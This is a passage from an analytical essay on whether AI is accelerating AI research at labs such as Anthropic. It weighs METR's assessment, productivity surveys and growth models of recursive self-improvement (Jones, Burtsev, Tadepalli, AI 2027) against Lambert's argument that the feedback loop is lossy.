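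There are signs of the second. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done that by hand. With 45 times the code, the formula would give 6.7 times the output. That result depends much more on how well code can substitute for other work than the result for a roughly eightfold increase, which happens to depend on it very little.

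Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the loss between effort and output more directly, in software development outside the laboratories. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A release isn't a research result, and releases vary in how much they contain, so the ratio doesn't carry over to AI laboratories. Still, the gap is a large, measured example of the kind of loss Lambert describes.

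More output per researcher doesn't speed up the laboratory by the same factor either, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the overall speed-up is the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55. If each researcher does 2.8 times as much, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires each researcher to do 3.5 times as much. On these assumptions, eight times the code led to a bit less than twice the progress, before any discount for wordy or useless code.

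### What people report, and what trials found

Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would without AI. The same figure appears in the model's system card (its published safety and capability report). Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues used reported gains of this kind to estimate how strong the feedback loop is.

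The system card also stated that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a fourfold increase in productivity would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace in the spring, so either the employees overestimated their productivity or the company underestimated its effect.

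Outside Anthropic, people report smaller gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found median gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how it asked the question. When it asked about speed, the median was 3 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one. Anthropic's poll asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce this problem, but METR suspects that respondents to the company's surveys still think in terms of speed.

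Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who know how badly people judge their own productivity, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

METR had distrusted such answers since a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers in the trial took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

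METR's attempt to repeat the trial mostly showed how hard such trials have become to run. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers from August 2025 and again decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Developers from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimates are probably too low.

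In another follow-up study, METR (2026) used records of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that the tool made the assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but treated this as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people choose to use agents where they help most.

There is still no good randomised trial of researchers using the agents of late 2026. The surveys and session records fit both accounts, because they show large gains in particular tasks but not how much those gains speed up development of the next model.

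### Denain's reading, and what METR saw inside Anthropic

JS Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, discussed the published figures with Lambert on 22 September in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). Denain didn't think they were very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in human labour or compute. He also didn't see them as strong evidence that AI would soon do the whole job of an AI researcher.

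Denain was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, about every month. This suggests they find it valuable. But part of the growth could come from researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the chart may not have counted, and rising use doesn't show how much research gets done. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute running coding agents has the same weakness as evidence.

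Denain also said that better evidence might come from the laboratories' own data on how much each new training method reduces the compute they need. A sudden improvement there would be an early warning. He wasn't convinced that the alarm among people inside the laboratories reflected such an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish similar data, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

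Denain's reading of the public figures holds up well, but much better evidence about progress appeared six weeks later. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal benchmark scores, compute records and about fifteen interviewees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

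The public evidence for a speedup comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability built from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

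METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

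Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version estimated it at just below two and said it might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

This is the strongest evidence against Lambert so far. He had expected AI help mainly to sustain progress as scaling gets more expensive, but Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. The apparent speedup also surprised people who disagree with Lambert, such as Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

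Lambert could reply that the pace has jumped before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A new method can bring rapid progress that later levels off, as in his series of S-curves. He could add that ECI rewards well-specified tasks. When Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. But the first reply holds only if METR is wrong about how much of the current acceleration comes from AI.

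The same doubling also fits Lambert's account in one respect, because it seems to have taken a much larger increase in labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimates that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, that finding them also takes experiments, and that each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. If these figures are roughly right, most of the extra labour does not produce extra progress, so "lossy" is a fair description.

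Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same estimate. Ideas get harder to find, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep Anthropic at its new pace. The company has apparently kept that pace for months, so Cotra infers that the help has been growing fast enough to offset the losses. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part Lambert and other outsiders would most want to see.

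## How strong must the feedback be for progress to accelerate by itself?

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, but this doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. A laboratory could get one large boost from AI and then continue at the new speed. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each round of improvements has to add more research ability than is needed to offset the easy discoveries it uses up. Lambert expects the easy discoveries to run out too quickly for that.

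### The complexity brake

Lambert's oldest argument for this is the "complexity brake", an idea he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen and Mark Greaves wrote about it in an October 2011 MIT Technology Review article disputing futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because each closer look reveals more variation.

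This doesn't apply very well to language models. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought human-level AI would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. The brake mainly affects the first route, and language models came from the third. Lambert's own evidence is about the work of building models, which he says keeps getting more complex.

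The passage he quotes at Interconnects also cites an unnamed study in which the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen ever since. This is out of date for at least the United States, where patent grants per person have been above their nineteenth-century level in recent decades. It is also a poor measure. If a population doubles while its patents rise by half, patents per person fall by a quarter, although people are inventing more each year than before. Patent counts also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent.

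Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil's general answer to such claims is his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that when a technology approaches a barrier, people invent another that gets past it. That has often happened, but we can't tell from it how much more effort each new invention will take.

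In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more research. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

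So there is good evidence for something like Allen's brake. But chips still improved exponentially for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI can supply extra researchers fast enough, AI progress needn't slow either, even as new ideas get harder to find.

### How a lossy loop can still explode

The simplest model of a technology that helps to improve itself is this equation:

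$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

A is the level of the technology, k sets the overall speed, and r controls how strongly the level feeds back into the speed. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A grows in a straight line. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth keeps speeding up until it reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation makes A infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes that infinite value literally. Something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before that date.

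Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a more detailed version in 1995, with two kinds of loss:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort and poor coordination. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.7 and the team stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts A's growth rate by 38 percent.

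Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips, C, stays the same. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, the labour available is L = CA, because AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

So r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8. When A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, but it does only 1.41 times as much research because some of the work is duplicated. Ideas also get harder to find, so the same amount of research produces only 62 percent as much growth. Together, these effects lower the growth rate by 13 percent. If β is 0.3, r is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by 15 percent each time A doubles.

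The table shows both loops next to linear and exponential growth, with A starting at 1 and k set to 1.

| Time | Linear (r = 0) | r = 0.8 | Exponential (r = 1) | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 148 | asymptote |

The loop in the last column still explodes, even though it wastes a lot of effort on duplication and new ideas keep getting harder to find. Lambert's requirement that the loop lose no efficiency is therefore too strict.

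The r = 0.8 column is also a problem for Lambert's case. That loop never explodes, but it grows with the fifth power of time, which is far from a straight line on this scale. With λ at 0.5, linear growth would require β to be 1.5. Ideas would have to get harder to find so quickly that each doubling of the AI workforce brought no increase in yearly progress.

Lambert's second friction gives him a better argument for nearly linear growth. It is more about a ceiling set by the intuition of a few researchers than about steady duplication. Once a laboratory reaches that ceiling, more AI labour adds nothing, so λ is effectively zero and r is 1 − β. With β at 0.7, A would then grow roughly as time to the power 1.4, only a bit faster than linear.

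Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the waste its own term. AI capability makes research more productive, but only some of that gain survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. Burtsev compares what survives with how quickly research gets harder:

$$R = \frac{\text{share that survives} \times \text{potential gain}}{\text{rate at which research gets harder}}$$

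The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. So if the potential gain is three times the rate at which research gets harder, the loop amplifies itself as long as more than a third of the gain remains after losses. A laboratory that lost half of the gain would still have an R of 1.5.

In Burtsev's model, the current speed of progress doesn't show whether a laboratory's R is above or below 1. More chips or more people can make progress very fast while R is below 1, and progress may look ordinary for a while after R rises above 1. This limits what anyone can conclude from METR's finding.

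Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's published results, tools and former employees. Neither company's feedback loop would sustain itself alone, but in Burtsev's model the pair has a combined R of 1.2. Estimating R for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

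### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether today's loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be greater than 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per ECI point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or λ/β in Jones's notation. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers and experimental compute have both grown at about that rate. The two growth rates are equal, so the return is 1.

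Moore's law shows how high this number can be even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, a return of around 5. But Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each time effective compute doubles, a model gains about 4.5 points. (The figure is 6.5 in the formula because economists measure growth in natural logarithms, where one unit is a 2.7-fold increase.)

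Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so they work out how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. Since the return is 1, the answer is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research effort by 15 percent.

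For comparison, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported this spring. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087 \qquad\qquad 1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

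On these figures, the loop had a little over half the strength needed for progress to accelerate by itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product may have been even lower.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calibration. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the choice of estimate can reverse the answer. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the estimates they list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

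| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent is enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling, since OpenAI's use of coding agents for research has grown so quickly. That would lower the return and raise the threshold. Also, dividing the two growth rates gives the right answer only while progress is steady, so it would not work for a laboratory whose progress was starting to accelerate.

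The 6.5 figure depends on treating better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. If that holds, better algorithms would raise capability by less when the stock of chips is fixed, and the feedback loop would be weaker than it looks.

The 9 percent figure is also flawed because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. The survey also measured how much faster people work. Research effort should rise by less than that because it includes experimental compute as well.

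Another way to estimate the middle number, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor that older work puts between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher factor, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach 15 percent. With the lower factor, even the whole budget would fall just short. No laboratory publishes the share, and the factor comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models, but the calculation suggests that 15 percent would be hard to reach.

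The strongest reason to expect the answer to change is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero across those 16 points, the last point would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Anthropic employees have since reported a roughly twelvefold gain. If the rise from fourfold to twelvefold took fewer than about seven ECI points, the gain per point would also be above the threshold, although this relies on the same kind of self-report.

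The calibration also leaves out a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues set this loop aside because it is slower. It still adds to the total feedback, so AI progress could accelerate even if the research loop is too weak on its own.

### Growth spurts

A feedback loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration.

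Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can make only the second one more efficient. If their costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process like this:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If each process costs $1 million at first, the total is $2 million. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total to $1.1 million, and making it a thousand times as efficient reduces it to $1.001 million. The improvements to the second process may look explosive the whole time, but however long AI continues them, the total can't fall below the $1 million that the first process costs.

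A spurt can also end because a process is near its limit. If a chip program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making finished models less expensive to run, and least where it takes many, such as in finding better architectures.

This is the most precise version of Lambert's case in the economics of AI. He expects AI to make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing" without finding the next paradigm, which would look like a growth spurt. But the spurt ends only if AI stays poor at the neglected part. If models also learn to improve architectures, the first process starts to get easier and the limit moves.

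### Does a fixed cycle prevent an explosion?

The equations so far assume that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the "generation time" and argues that it determines how explosive growth can become.

If the generation time is fixed, progress cannot have a vertical asymptote. Only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total stays finite.

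Growth in separate cycles can still be very fast. Suppose each cycle takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and it passes 10 trillion at the end of the third year. Under the continuous version of the same rule, A would go to infinity at six months, when the version with separate cycles has only reached 2. Despite this difference in theory, anyone living through three years of the version with separate cycles would probably call it an explosion.

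The cycles have to shorten fast enough for progress to reach an asymptote. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then works twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In a loop like this, the size of each improvement hardly matters, because A can go to infinity even if every cycle adds the same fixed amount.

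Ord thinks it very unlikely that real cycles can shrink towards zero. An AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more.

He therefore expects a different sequence if an explosion happens. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI takes over and cycles get shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different argument. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double more often than about every ten months, however much research the laboratory fits into each cycle.

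Kurzweil is closer to this position than to the popular idea of the singularity. In a 2003 exchange that Ord cites, he preferred an equation whose solution grows doubly exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

A fast takeoff can happen without an asymptote, so none of this is enough to support Lambert's forecast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

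Ord also warns against reading too much into the 9 percent or the 15 percent. Whether growth ends in an asymptote depends on the whole relationship between capability and progress, including at levels of capability that nobody has reached, so measuring the feedback today gives some evidence but can't settle the question. Small errors also matter a great deal near the threshold, and measurements of AI capability are noisy.

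### Two papers that find an explosion possible

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is "consistent with the existing evidence". The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues and agree that AI hasn't yet crossed the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

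Their main calculation is about a later stage, when AI does all the research. The AI workforce then grows in step with efficiency, as in the version of Jones's equation above, and progress accelerates if the return to research is greater than 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

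The estimate of a year and a half comes from average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the pace rises tenfold in 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with Lambert's second friction. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if they never got in each other's way. Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.36 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 44 months instead of 17. So duplication could delay an explosion by years even if it doesn't stop one.

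The estimates of the return are also uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas include values well below 1. The underlying study used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. Its data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains from chips may look like gains from ideas. Chan and colleagues say this would make the return look too high, but that most estimates leave out post-training, which could make it look too low.

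Lambert could also object that the calculation assumes AI can do every research task, including the ones he thinks will stay with people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) drops this assumption. In Jones's original equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

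Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Progress in one can't make up for a lack of progress in the other. If AI can't do some essential tasks, research has to wait for people to do them, however efficient the AI is. Even AI that can do almost everything has to spread the same chips across more tasks if it never gets more efficient.

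The first of these failures is Lambert's human bottleneck, and the model shows how tight it would be. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers and σ how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. With unlimited AI labour, research output still can't exceed this ceiling:

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

If σ is 0, every task is needed in fixed proportions, and the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the researchers could do without AI.

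| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling when σ = 0 | Ceiling when σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

Amdahl's law gives the lowest ceiling, and even modest flexibility raises it greatly. But the 0.61 figure comes from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured σ for tasks inside an AI laboratory.

An explosion requires a return above 1 from each kind of progress. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI improves about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45. It is based on METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Frontier time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread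 of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software rather than more compute.

Both central estimates are above the threshold for progress to accelerate by itself, but they are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and 49 percent ended in an explosion. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

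The result that capability is growing fast enough is much less solid than the 3.45 figure makes it look. It measures the difficulty of a research task by the time a person needs for it, and it assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length. Lambert claims that the hardest parts of research require intuition and making many ideas work together, which may have little to do with how long a task takes. METR's tasks also have clear goals, so they mostly leave out this kind of work. If AI remains unable to do it, the share of tasks that AI can do will stop rising, however long time horizons become.

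The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. But the model could also understate acceleration, because it would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person could as only a gain in efficiency. It therefore can't describe an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

Crossing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a fast takeoff. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of all the research done so far would eventually raise the growth rate by about 5 percent, so progress would become ten times as fast only after around 47 doublings. The ideas would surely run out before then. At 2.2, the top of Tadepalli's range for whichever return is lower, the same speedup would take fewer than three doublings.

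## Would AI as good as the best researchers remove these limits?

Lambert's frictions apply to agents that help people do research, but the case for an intelligence explosion is mainly about AI that does the whole job better than people. Such an AI could make many ideas work together in one model, since the best human researchers can. Nobody would have to think up its tasks. A company could copy the AI, including its intuition, as easily as any other file, so the judgement of a few people would no longer limit the pace of research. Only the shortage of computing power for experiments would clearly remain.

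Ryan Greenblatt raised this objection in an April 2025 comment on the first of Lambert's two essays. Lambert had argued at Interconnects that research could accelerate as much as AI 2027 predicts only if the only bottlenecks were compute efficiency and the difficulty of implementing ideas. Greenblatt objected that, in the scenario, the largest speed-ups come after AI has also taken over the messy parts of research, such as exploring data and looking for new paradigms.

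### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

The scenario, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote as a story, rests on a chain of estimates. Greenblatt restates it like this:

1. Within a few years, companies build a "superhuman coder" that can do all of the engineering in AI research. This makes research about 5 times as fast.
2. Without AI help, people would need about 5 more years to get from there to a "superhuman AI researcher", which beats people at all of AI research. With AI help, they need much less.
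3. Using a fifth of its computing power, a company runs 200,000 copies of that researcher, each 40 times as fast as a person. Research is now about 25 times as fast as it would be with people alone, so a year of progress takes about two weeks.
4. The speed-ups continue far beyond human level.

Greenblatt calls the scenario aggressive but plausible. He thinks the first speed-up would be closer to 3 than 5, and he notes that the scenario contains no real argument for the last step.

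The third step already allows for a lot of loss. The copies amount to 8 million researchers, which would be 8,000 times the labour of a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, for only 25 times the speed. So Lambert can't refute this estimate just by pointing out that millions of agents would get in each other's way. He has to argue that the losses would be even larger, or that AI won't reach this stage.

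The table shows how long the second step would take under different assumptions. In the last two columns, the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each year's worth of progress until it reaches 25.

| Work left for unaided people | Research always 3 times as fast | Speed-up rises from 3 to 25 | Speed-up rises from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 years | 20 months | 8 months | 6 months |
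| 10 years | 40 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 30 years | 120 months | 50 months | 36 months |

Greenblatt's lower starting figure adds only about two months to the 5-year estimate. The amount of work left and whether AI gets better at the rest of research along the way matter much more. If AI doesn't get better at the rest, 30 years of human work still takes 10 years.

In a short reply, Lambert rejected the fivefold speed-up, partly because research had already become much faster, and said the rest of the argument was "downstream" of it. He also thought there was little evidence for the 5-year estimate. Greenblatt agreed that the estimate wasn't well grounded, but said that anyone who wants to forecast has to guess at such numbers. He suggested focusing future arguments on the first step. He thought AI that automated all engineering would make overall progress perhaps 2 to 4 times as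 fast, once he allowed for growing training compute.

The evidence since then favours Greenblatt on that step. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. That puts the company near the bottom of his range, and people there still take part in the engineering. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its estimate doesn't show that the second step will be quick.

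Kokotajlo's team has revised its numbers in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original model, put full coding automation about 3–5 years later, largely because the team expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. After METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They again expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

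These swings show how much the team's forecasts depend on a few uncertain quantities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the replacement model for this. One of that model's settings controls whether AI models' time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it alone could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

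### Can a laboratory train research taste?

Greenblatt expects that unaided people with a fixed stock of chips would take 3–10 years to complete the second step, rather than something like 30. His first reason is that researchers got from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years. The gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher feels much smaller to him than that.

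As Greenblatt acknowledges, that decade is a poor guide to progress with a fixed stock of chips, because companies kept buying more. It may greatly overstate such progress. Gundlach and colleagues studied roughly the same years and attributed most of the algorithmic gains they could reconstruct to changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

His second reason is that laboratories could train research taste directly. An AI would propose a change to a model, and reinforcement learning would reward it if an experiment showed that the change improved performance. The AI could also practise by forecasting the results of training runs. Skills learned this way might carry over to research that is harder to check, as many current abilities have carried over to tasks outside training.

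This would probably work best for small ideas. A lab that tests changes with five-minute training runs can give an AI 288 rewards a day on each chip, but if each test takes a month, it can give only 12 a year. The AI would get far more practice at recognising tweaks that help a small model than ideas whose value appears only at full scale. Greenblatt says only that small-scale training "might transfer".

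Published research is also a poor source of lessons in taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, point out that papers leave out failed attempts and the reasons for giving up on an approach. A model that learns from papers therefore gets few examples of researchers abandoning bad ideas. The leading laboratories have an advantage if they keep good records of their own failures.

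Lambert accepted 3–10 years for some kinds of progress, but not for AI research. He wrote that models' improvements in some areas didn't necessarily give them better logic, scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt thought this might be their main disagreement. He conceded that if current methods make almost no progress on large parts of the problem, AI would get stuck before it matched human researchers, even if engineering became much faster.

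### Is AI's research judgement improving?

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude for open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

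The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. It preferred those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

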